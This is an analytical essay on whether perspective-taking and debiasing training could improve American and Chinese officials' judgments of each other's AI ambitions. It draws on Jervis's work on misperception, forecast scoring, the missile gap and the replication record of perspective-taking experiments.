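# Can debiasing and perspective-taking training improve elite judgments about AI rivals?

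## Misjudging a rival, and how to tell whether training helps

Debiasing is any training, instruction or procedure meant to reduce a systematic error in judgment. Perspective-taking is trying to imagine what another party sees, believes, wants or fears, with or without sympathy for that party. Researchers have tried both on students, negotiators and intelligence analysts. Far fewer have tested whether they help the officials, military officers, analysts, legislators and heads of AI companies, especially in the United States and China, whose guesses about a rival's AI plans shape policy.

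Leaders can do harm by overestimating a rival's ambitions or by underestimating them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that American officials may be making roughly the first mistake now, by believing that China is rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, when it is not. They worry that if this belief takes hold, Chinese leaders could feel compelled to start racing. A race would waste money, and they also expect it to make war more likely and to push developers to skimp on safety, perhaps so much that people lose control of the systems altogether.

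Officials may instead be too trusting. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that the US political class long assumed that economic liberalisation would liberalise China politically, and was far too slow to see that Beijing meant to overturn the existing order. An official who made a similar mistake about AI might agree to limits that only one side keeps. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, so officials will have to act on guesses about the other side's intentions in those talks.

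### How people misread a rival

Some tension between rivals arises without either side misjudging the other. John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, according to Foreign Policy's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?*, and the political scientist Robert Jervis worked out its logic in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony, whatever the British intended. Suppose an American lab trains an AI model to find weaknesses in the software that runs American power stations. The same model can find weaknesses in Chinese ones, and Chinese planners would be right to notice this. Perspective-taking training would not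 remove that capability, though it may help each side understand why the other has reacted.

In Jervis's account, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of being exploited, which means holding back while the other side does not. A state that could withstand the loss can wait and see. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. Anyone who believes that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest shares the advocates' reasoning, and will treat even a small chance that China is racing to build it as a reason to race too.

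Attribution asymmetry, by contrast, is the mistake of explaining one's own side's actions as defensive and the same actions by the other side as aggressive. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, proposed that people attribute a rival's unwelcome behaviour to the rival's own motives and overlook how their own actions contributed, but readily take credit for behaviour that suits them. He added that people who make no effort to hide their intentions assume that everyone can see them. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph on American and Chinese perceptions, describes how US policymakers during the 1967 Vietnam truce took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as evidence of aggressive intent, while the United States was itself sending in more troops and supplies. An American official making the same mistake about AI would describe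 the Pentagon's AI contracts as deterrence and the Chinese army's as preparation for an attack.

Mirror imaging is the assumption that a rival reasons the way you do. An American executive who would give almost anything to reach superintelligence first may assume that Chinese leaders feel the same, although Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, thinks the two countries want different things from the technology. In 1961, the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used a similar term, "mirror image", for something else. On a visit to the Soviet Union, he had found that Russians held much the same distorted picture of Americans as Americans held of them. Abbe sees the same pattern between Washington and Beijing.

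Overconfidence means being more certain of one's judgments than their track record justifies. An analyst is overconfident if she is "95 percent sure" that a Chinese lab has nothing better than the models it has released, but her statements at that level of confidence prove true only seven times in ten. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) found widespread overconfidence among national security officials. Unlike attribution asymmetry, overconfidence can skew judgments in either direction, since a person can be much too sure that a rival is dangerous or that it is harmless.

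Jervis thought in 1968 that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Some officials in every bureaucracy see suspicion as their job, officials feel that they are playing safe when they assume the worst, and people who do not feel threatening find it hard to believe that they frighten anyone. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) added that cooperation is often less dramatic than threats. For instance, Western commentators gave little attention to the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War.

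He also knew of cases in which people overestimated a rival's fear. In the 1930s many in Britain attributed German hostility largely to fear of encirclement, and before the 1973 war Israelis thought that Egypt feared an attack. Overestimating or underestimating a rival's fear can lead to war. In what Jervis called the spiral model, two states with bridgeable differences can frighten each other into fighting. Deterrence theory addresses a different danger, that an aggressor will underestimate how willing its opponents are to fight. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, likewise lists failed appeasement and the failure to prepare for war alongside arms races and conflict spirals.

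The claim that suspicion is the more common error is an impression from historical cases, and Jervis himself warned that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relations. Even if the claim holds on average, it is weak evidence about any one rival. Jervis thought the long dispute between supporters of the spiral and deterrence models was mostly a disagreement about what the Soviet Union wanted. The dispute over China and AI may likewise be mostly about what China wants, which a psychological finding about people in general cannot settle.

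### Warmth, accuracy and policy

Researchers who study training often conflate three outcomes. The first is warmer feelings towards the other group, which they usually measure by asking people how favourably they rate it. The second is more accurate beliefs, which they can measure only if they have something to check the beliefs against. The third is more cooperative policy choices, such as backing an agreement or sharing more in a bargaining game. Abbe similarly separates perspective-taking from empathic concern, because a person can understand how an adversary sees things without caring about the adversary.

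Suppose a hundred officials attend a workshop and estimate the chance that a rival state will secretly break an agreed cap on the size of AI training runs within a year. Their average estimate falls from 70 percent before the workshop to 40 percent after it, they report friendlier feelings towards the rival, and more of them would sign the next agreement. The workshop improved their judgment if the rival was going to keep to the cap, but made it worse if the rival already had a hidden data centre running. The organisers' questionnaires would show the same results in both cases.

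Policy choices are also a poor measure of accuracy, because they depend on how much harm each mistake would do as well as on beliefs. Jervis raised this point against his own hypothesis, arguing that officials who exaggerate a rival's hostility might do worse, by their own values, if they corrected for it. Suppose an official correctly estimates a one-in-five chance that a rival is hostile. If misplaced trust would do ten times as much harm as a needless arms race, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from trusting and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from arming, so a well-informed official would arm.

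Whether a hawkish choice is a misjudgment then depends on how much harm a needless race would do. In the 1970s Richard Perle, then a Senate aide, argued that if the Russians turned out to be peaceful, an American buildup would waste money but do no other harm. Jervis quoted this as an example of failing to see that a buildup can alarm a peaceful rival. Rendall and colleagues would judge the harm from a needless AI race to be far greater still. A researcher who counts every hawkish choice as a misjudgment has taken a side in that argument, perhaps without noticing.

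### Scoring a judgment

Accuracy includes both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which statements prove true. For example, about 70 percent of the things a well-calibrated analyst calls 70 percent likely will happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell true statements from false ones by giving the true ones higher probabilities. An analyst who knows that half the statements on a list are true can be perfectly calibrated by giving each one 50 percent, but those estimates don't help anyone tell which statements are true. An analyst who gives 95 percent to every true statement and 60 percent to every false one discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because 60 percent is far too high for statements that are all false.

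The Brier score reflects both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and the colleague whose sorting was flawless scores about 0.18.

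Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that a rival lab will release a new model by the end of June. The first says 0.9 and the second says 0.6. June ends without a release, so the first scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The second did better on this question but isn't necessarily the better forecaster, because events with a true probability of 90 percent fail to happen one time in ten. If they had given these probabilities for each of ten releases, and nine had come on time, the first would average 0.09 and the second 0.18. Friedman makes the same point with a general who gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses. Only a long run of such predictions can show whether the general judges badly or was unlucky.

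Whether the workshop improves the officials' forecasts depends on how often rivals of this sort cheat. Moving from 0.7 to 0.4 improves their score from 0.49 to 0.16 if the rival keeps to the cap, but worsens it from 0.09 to 0.36 if the rival cheats. If such rivals cheat with frequency q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the forecaster controls only the first term. The move from 0.7 to 0.4 therefore helps when q is below 0.55 and hurts when q is above it, and nothing in the workshop reveals q.

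A course can also improve overconfident people's scores just by getting them to move every estimate towards 50 percent. That improvement is useful, but they may have learned nothing about China.

### Why intentions are harder to score than events

A state's intentions are much harder to check than a release date, which is a matter of record. Jervis treats intentions as the actions a state feels it will take across a wide range of future situations, most of which never arise. Leaders may not know what they would do in those situations, and new leaders may want something else. Jervis thought that a state's intentions can be impossible to determine after the fact, even with all the relevant records available, and he noted that historians still could not be sure whether Britain had read Germany correctly before 1914.

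A state's own policy also affects the evidence about its rival. If a rival never attacks, deterrence may have worked, or the rival may never have intended to attack. If Chinese leaders begin a sprint to superintelligence after the United States has begun one, American hawks who predicted the Chinese sprint will have been right partly because they acted on their forecast.

Training could be judged by how well people reason instead of whether their conclusions are correct, but someone can be right without reasoning better than those who are wrong. Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the British Foreign Office, correctly concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the status quo. He explained that he "knew the Germans better", but Jervis doubts that he had better evidence or arguments than the officials who disagreed with him. Churchill,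 by Jervis's account, fitted each Nazi action into his existing view just as Chamberlain did. A course in open-mindedness would have given Vansittart and Churchill low marks, even though they were right about Germany.

Researchers can partly work around the problem. They can score forecasts of events that a given intention would make more likely. They can survey people on the other side and compare the answers with outsiders' guesses, though officials may have reason to lie. In a laboratory game they can give the opponent known instructions, but that opponent is not a government. They can also test whether beliefs are coherent. Friedman randomly assigned officials one of two opposite forms of some questions, so the average probabilities for the two forms should add up to 100 percent. A departure from that total reveals a bias even when nobody knows the right answer, but coherent beliefs can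 still be false.

Without some check of this kind, a study can show only that training changed how people see. In a 1961 experiment that Jervis describes, Hans Toch and Richard Schulte showed police students ambiguous pictures that could be seen as violent. Advanced students saw more violence than beginners did. The course may have made them better at recognizing violence, or it may have taught them to see violence that was not there. Nobody could say which, because the pictures had no correct reading.

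### What makes a trial believable

A second weakness of the police comparison is that students who reach the end of a police course may differ from beginners in ways unrelated to the teaching. A randomised trial assigns the training by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Friedman ran one by giving a random subset of officials two minutes of reading about overconfidence before a survey and comparing their scores with those of officials who had not read it.

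Preregistration means researchers publicly record their hypothesis, measures and analysis before they collect data. Without it, a team that asks several questions each about warmth, accuracy and policy can report only whichever answers happened to change.

Publication bias arises because journals and authors prefer positive results. If twenty teams test a useless workshop, about one of them will find an effect by luck at the usual threshold of statistical significance. If only that team publishes, readers will see only evidence that the workshop works.

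When a study is repeated with new participants and the original effect does not reappear, the replication has failed. The first result may have been a fluke, or the effect may depend on conditions that changed. Abbe cites a comparison of Americans and Chinese on twelve cognitive tasks that found very few differences, even on tasks where earlier studies had reported them. She writes that the two populations may be more alike than those studies implied, or that the testing situation may affect both in the same way. She still recommends teaching American security staff about cultural differences in thinking, so course designers will have to decide which reported differences are credible enough to teach.

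## What American and Chinese elites believe about each other's AI aims

Training can only improve judgments that people make. Five of these judgments matter a great deal in the AI rivalry: whether Chinese leaders are trying to build superhuman AI first, how far behind China is, what American chip controls are for, why the other side agreed to talk, and whether it would keep to a limit.

Most evidence of what elites think about these questions comes from public statements, which are an imperfect guide to belief. Van Jackson, a former Pentagon strategist, wrote in *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* (Security in Context, 2023) that virtually all opinion-makers in both capitals are hawks, because nobody wants to look weak or naive about the enemy. A senator who privately puts the chance of a Chinese sprint at 20 percent has little reason to say so on television.

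Surveys get closer to private opinion, but one large survey of both countries' elites is old and was not about AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015) found substantial gaps in how Americans and Chinese perceived each side's basic traits. It also found that people who thought their own country exceptional did not necessarily think badly of the other. Abbe's review of the later literature concludes that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, though American views may be growing more negative.

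### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026).

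These statements are mostly about what Americans should do, and they assume that a rival is racing too. Rendall and colleagues doubt this. They cite the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have built and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and gain from competitive policies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that the actual race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States.

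Chinese policy gives the sceptics some support. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan whose headline targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

There is evidence on the other side too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping ordering China in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the final goal was superintelligence. The Bank of China has promised a trillion yuan of investment. Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States.

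Most of this would be true in either case. A government that cared only about adoption would still finance AI and worry about losing its engineers. Wu's remark is better evidence, but of Alibaba's aims rather than the government's. American executives make similar remarks, and people don't treat those as statements of the White House's private plans.

How China uses its scarce chips would reveal more about its aims than speeches do. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would concentrate them in one or two laboratories and hide the work, even if hospitals and factories had to wait. Judging by the public record, Chinese policy looks more like an effort to spread AI through the economy than a race to superintelligence. But that record would reveal little about a secret programme, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that outsiders must infer Beijing's intentions from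 public messaging because its internal deliberations are opaque. China's leaders may also have started racing since 2025, even if they were not doing so then.

### What China wants in general

Views about Chinese AI policy often rest on broader views about China's ambitions. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) tests the common American view that China means to replace the United States as the leading power. People in both parties have held that view, including Rush Doshi, who helped design Joe Biden's China policy, and Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official.

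Three political scientists used computer-assisted text analysis to track three phrases in 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi Jinping's speeches: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power, more concerned with its own stability than with the outside world, and that its aims are limited and mostly regional. The leadership cares about borders, sovereignty and trade, and most of these concerns are older than the People's Republic. If so, a hostile American military posture in the Pacific may be creating unnecessary tension.

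Governments rarely announce that they want to dominate anyone. A reader commenting on Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter essay defending the article, objected that official Chinese discourse would probably look much the same whether or not China had secret ambitions. The essay counters that Chinese leaders say these things to their own people, in schools and on the evening news, which makes it harder to act otherwise later.

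How much China's peaceful rhetoric should change an analyst's mind depends on how likely she thinks an ambitious China would be to produce it. Suppose she gives even odds that China is content with the status quo, and thinks a contented China would produce this rhetoric with probability 0.95 and an ambitious one with probability 0.9. Reading all 12,000 articles should then move her from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9), or about 51 percent. If she accepts that the rhetoric would harm an ambitious government's interests, and lowers the second figure to 0.6, the same articles should move her to about 61 percent. She can't work out which figure to use by counting phrases more carefully.

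Critics replied in the same journal (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues 2026, *Correspondence*). One letter, in the selection that ChinaMed (2026) published, argues that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance" have risen with its capabilities, as clashes with its neighbours show. Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants* also reports the charge that Kang and his co-authors chose their evidence selectively. The first objection seems to me more damaging, since it accepts the main finding and still leaves China's neighbours with plenty to fear. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), also in *Correspondence*, instead welcomed "a much-needed challenge to the consensus".

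Even if we knew how ambitious a country was overall, we still wouldn't know its aims for AI. A country with modest ambitions may still rush to build superintelligence if it fears what a rival would do with it. A country with grand ambitions may decide that putting robots in every factory is a more reliable way to gain power.

### How far behind China is

In April 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, dismissed a question suggesting that China was rapidly catching up, and praised Anthropic's Mythos model as a step that would keep America ahead, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. In June he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. When asked about chips in November, he said the Chinese were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should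 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These remarks are consistent, because a person can be well ahead and still fear losing the lead more than anything else. But nobody could score them, because Bessent gave no date or measure. China could be years behind in making chips, months behind in model quality and ahead in using AI, all at once.

Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese state media and commentators who think the Trump administration fears that China is gaining the upper hand, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expect more American controls, which they think will speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

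Both camps can find support in the same facts. Bessent mentioned that Chinese firms had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they may buy under licence. He took this as a sign that they were trying to build their own supply, though he thinks they are far behind. It could also mean that Chinese buyers think their own chips are nearly good enough, or that the government would rather use worse chips than depend on an American supplier. Choosing between these explanations would require evidence of why the firms ordered so few.

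A dispute about copying makes it harder to estimate the gap between American and Chinese models. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. China denies it, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). If the accusation is true, Chinese models' test scores partly reflect American work and may overstate how well Chinese laboratories would do without it.

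### What the chip controls are for

American officials describe the controls as a security measure. Bessent told CNBC in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the United States wanted only to "de-risk" its economic ties with China. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

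Other Americans have been less careful. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A Chinese official looking for proof of containment could find it in that phrase. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Liang (2026) expresses the Chinese worry more politely, asking whether the leading powers can compete without letting rivalry "harden into domination or permanent confrontation".

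Security and containment overlap, though, so it is not very useful to ask which one the Americans are after. If they believe that their lead keeps them safe, then holding China back is the security measure. A Chinese analyst who concludes that the controls exist to keep China behind is right. He would be wrong to infer that Americans want China poor, or that they would keep the controls whatever China did. An American official who assumed that the Chinese could see her defensive motive would be making the mistake that Jervis described.

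The policy has been too inconsistent to settle the matter. Rendall and colleagues point out that the administration had loosened the controls by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and they take this as a sign that it was not racing consistently. But a suspicious observer in Beijing could see the same sales as a plan to keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips.

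### Why the other side is talking, and whether it would keep its word

The two governments have talked about AI several times. China's Commerce Ministry announced in September 2026 that they had held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That month Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November, by Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

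Each side has explained the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. In May, Bessent said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The Chinese commentators in Asia Times said that Washington had asked for a summit on AI because China was gaining. Both could be right, since a country can be ahead while its lead shrinks. But neither explanation gives much weight to the possibility that the other government is worried about the technology itself. Someone who believes that a rival agreed to talk out of weakness will probably expect it to stop talking when it feels stronger.

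The two governments' public positions on limiting AI are further apart. At Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Taken at face value, these positions make China the more willing partner. An American sceptic would reply that the country that is behind has the most to gain from limits, and that it gives up nothing by calling for them while the other side refuses.

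What counts as keeping an agreement may also be unclear. Bessent first described the November understanding as covering "any military decisions" and then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version but not the second, so two analysts could agree on every fact about the skirmish and still disagree about whether China had kept its word.

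### Which judgments anyone can score

To test whether training helps, researchers have to turn these beliefs into questions with answers they can check. This is easy for some beliefs, as long as the question specifies a date and a measure. Checking others requires evidence from archives or defectors, and some beliefs concern events that never took place.

| Judgment | A question that would test it | When the answer arrives |
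|---|---|---|
| How far China's models lag | Will a Chinese laboratory match today's best American score on a named test by December 2027? | Within about a year |
| Where chip controls are heading | Will the United States license a chip better than the H200 for sale to China by December 2027? | Within about a year |
| Whether the alert channel works | Will both governments confirm by December 2028 that they have used it? | Within about two years |
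| Whether China is sprinting in secret | Had Chinese leaders ordered a crash programme by the end of 2026? | Perhaps decades, if records or witnesses emerge |
| How Chinese leaders understand the chip controls | What did they tell each other about American motives? | Perhaps decades, if records or witnesses emerge |
| Whether China would have raced anyway | What would Chinese leaders have done if the United States had held back? | Never |
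| Whether a rival would honour a limit nobody signed | Would it have cheated? | Never |

Asking whether Xi will name "superintelligence" as a national goal by 2028 would be ambiguous. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House statement in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi could now name it as a goal and mean ordinary AI, such as better software for tax offices.

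The forecasting questions that resolve soonest are mostly about capabilities and announced policy, so someone might become very good at forecasting Chinese model releases without understanding any better why China is building the models.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. The belief took hold after the Soviets tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. That December, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to field their first such missile between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and estimated that they could have 500 within two or three years after that. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

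The estimates then fell. In June 1961 the agencies put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, with the Air Force arguing for more and the Army and Navy for far fewer. In September, after studying new satellite photographs, they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. The United States had several dozen missiles by then, so the gap was in its favor.

Part of the mistake was about intentions. The 1957 estimate described what the Soviets *could* build if they tried hard, and many readers took it as a forecast of what they *would* build. Soviet leaders had decided to field only a handful of their clumsy first-generation missiles and wait for better ones. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. Perspective-taking training might have led an analyst to ask why a country with so many missiles needed to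 boast, or to take Khrushchev at his word.

Americans have also underestimated a rival. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that 1960s US forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had usually been too low.

It took about four years and a new kind of satellite to correct the count, even though the rockets were large and stood on launch pads beside railway lines. As Rendall and colleagues observe, AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A satellite photograph can show a data centre and perhaps how much power it draws, but not whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

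## Instructions to imagine another person's view: laboratory results and replications

The simplest training an official could get is an instruction to imagine being the rival before judging it. Psychologists have tested such instructions for decades, mostly on university students. In the standard exercise, participants see a photograph of someone from another social group and spend about five minutes writing about a typical day in that person's life. They are told to write "as if you were that person, looking at the world through his eyes". Other participants write about the same photograph without that instruction. Researchers then compare how the two sets describe, rate or treat people like the person pictured.

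An American official could do the same for a Chinese AI minister, and a Chinese official for the head of an American laboratory. None of the experiments below tested this. Their participants imagined pensioners, young Black men, spouses, strangers and members of groups invented by the experimenters.

### How the exercise is supposed to work

The claim that this exercise reduces bias goes back largely to Galinsky and Moskowitz's *Perspective-taking* (2000). In their account, people who imagine being an old man think about themselves, and then attribute their own traits to him because those traits are fresh in their minds. They built on a 1996 experiment by Davis and colleagues, in which people who took a stranger's perspective described the stranger with more of the traits they claimed for themselves, an effect psychologists call self-other overlap. Only the flattering traits carried over.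 Most people think well of themselves, so they think better of a group once they see it as similar to them.

Imagining another person's position may also change how people explain that person's behaviour. People tend to attribute their own actions to circumstances and other people's actions to character. In 1975 Regan and Totten asked observers to take the perspective of the person they were watching, and the observers began to explain that person's behaviour by the situation. This is the most promising mechanism for improving judgments about rivals, because attribution asymmetry is much the same habit applied to states. An American who imagined running a Chinese AI company might consider whether it was hoarding chips because of US export controls before concluding that the chips were for the army.

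Self-other overlap is less welcome, because it could make an analyst more prone to mirror imaging, the assumption that others think as she does. Seeing more of yourself in a pensioner is harmless and may be kind, but an analyst who sees more of herself in a foreign leader may come to like him more while predicting his behavior less accurately.

### The experiments behind the claim

In Galinsky and Moskowitz's first experiment, 37 students saw a photograph of an older man sitting near a newspaper stand and wrote about his day. Twelve were told to take his perspective, twelve were told to keep stereotypes out of the essay, and thirteen, the control group, received no special instruction. Raters who did not know which instruction each student had received scored the essays for stereotyping from 1 to 9. Perspective-takers averaged 4.4, the students suppressing stereotypes 5.4, and the control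 group 6.8. Perspective-takers also wrote the most warmly about the man.

The students then did a word-recognition task, pressing a key as soon as they could tell whether a string of letters was a word. People recognise a word faster when related ideas are already on their minds. The suppressors averaged 451 milliseconds on words such as "lonely" and "forgetful", against 529 for perspective-takers and 510 for the control group, so trying to avoid the stereotype seems to have kept it in mind. Galinsky and Moskowitz conclude that perspective-taking reduced nonconscious bias. But the significant comparison was between the suppressors and the other two groups together. This supports the weaker claim that perspective-taking avoided the side effect of suppression, rather than that it worked better than no instruction.

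In a second essay, about a different older man, perspective-takers again used fewer stereotypes than the control group, although nobody had repeated the instruction. In a third essay, about a young Black man, the three groups did not differ in stereotyping. Students said afterwards that they had been careful not to stereotype him, so there was little stereotyping left for the exercise to reduce. Perspective-takers still wrote more warmly about him.

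The second experiment, with 82 students in the analysis, tested the overlap explanation. Students rated themselves on 90 traits, wrote the essay, filled in unrelated questionnaires for about 15 minutes and then rated the elderly on the same traits. On the seven-point scale, the average gap between the two sets of ratings was 1.66 points for perspective-takers and 1.91 for the control group. Perspective-takers also gave the elderly lower scores on stereotypical traits such as "weak" and "dull". This time, they attributed their own unflattering traits to the elderly as well as their flattering ones.

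When Galinsky and Moskowitz adjusted statistically for overlap, the instructions no longer had a significant effect on stereotyping. That fits their explanation but is not strong evidence for it, because both measures came from the same students' ratings of the elderly on the same questionnaire, and a generous mood might have improved a student's scores on both.

The third experiment used arbitrary groups. Forty students estimated how many dots were on a screen, and each received computer feedback that they tended to overestimate. They were then split evenly among four conditions before rating overestimators and underestimators on ten good qualities, such as honesty and kindness. Total scores could range from 10 to 70.

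| What the students did first | Rating of own group | Rating of other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.8 | 42.8 | 10.0 |
| Recalled underestimating something themselves | 48.8 | 42.2 | 6.6 |
| Wrote about what the groups have in common | 45.6 | 41.2 | 4.4 |
| Wrote about a day in an underestimator's life | 47.8 | 47.0 | 0.8 |

Imagining an underestimator's day almost removed the students' favouritism towards their own group. Slightly more than half of the change came from students rating their own group lower, and the rise in their ratings of the other group fell just short of statistical significance. Students who rated the groups equally were right only because the computer had invented the difference between the groups. The American and Chinese governments do differ, so an official who comes to see them as equally honest or equally cautious may be judging them less accurately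 than before.

All three experiments were small. Psychologists often express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's d. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two groups of n people each at the usual threshold, the true difference has to be roughly

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

With twelve people in each group, that is about 1.1, which means about 86 percent of one group would score above the other group's average. With ten, it is about 1.25. Galinsky and Moskowitz improved their chances somewhat by pooling groups in their main comparisons. Even so, significant results from experiments this small tend to exaggerate the effect, so the claim needed testing on far more people.

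### Larger tests and partial successes

The largest test was a contest in which Lai and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing implicit racial preferences*, invited research teams to submit short methods for reducing people's implicit preference for White over Black people. They tried 17 methods on 17,021 participants in total. They measured the preference with the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort faces and words when White is paired with "good" and Black with "bad", and when the pairs are switched. Each method took less than five minutes online, and 300 to 400 people tried it in each sample, according to The Psychologist. By the formula above, samples of that size can detect a difference of about 0.2.

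Eight of the 17 methods worked. Three asked people to take a Black person's perspective and imagine the world "through their shoes", in the words of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, and that approach failed. Participants did better with examples that contradicted the stereotype or strategies for overriding a biased response. No method consistently changed the racial preferences that people stated openly.

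*Reducing implicit racial preferences* had two sequels with the same title. The first (2016) tested nine interventions, one of them a sham, on 6,321 participants. All nine reduced implicit preferences immediately, but none had any effect several hours to several days later. The second sequel separated the mental processes that contribute to a test score, such as associations and self-control, and found that perspective-taking had no reliable influence on any of them.

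These papers are good evidence against using the exercise to treat implicit racial bias. They are not direct replications of Galinsky and Moskowitz, who studied essays, trait ratings and word recognition, and whose participants mostly wrote about the elderly. Policy judgments are also very different from implicit preferences, which are measured from response times in milliseconds. Officials write memos about Chinese AI over days, with colleagues to correct them.

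Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The studies covered every kind of procedure, of which perspective-taking was only one. The changes in implicit measures were mostly small, and statistical checks suggested that publication bias may have inflated them. The meta-analysis also found no sign that changing an implicit measure led to changes in behaviour. A perspective-taking exercise might therefore change an official's score on such a measure without changing their decisions.

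Galinsky and three colleagues reported in 2006 that feeling powerful makes people less likely to take someone else's perspective. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated earlier experiments, failed to replicate this result, according to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications. If the result had held up, it would have been a reason to expect ministers and chief executives to be unusually bad at imagining a rival's view. The failed replication weakens that reason, but it does not show whether instructing them to imagine a rival's view would help.

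Imagining another person's view has also reduced bias in behaviour, which matters more than reaction times. In a 2011 experiment by Todd and colleagues, illustrated for textbook readers in Macmillan's *Reducing Prejudice With Perspective Taking*, White participants kept their distance from a Black interviewer when choosing a seat, but this bias disappeared among those who had first vividly imagined a day in the life of a young Black man. However, choosing a seat is a much simpler decision than choosing a policy.

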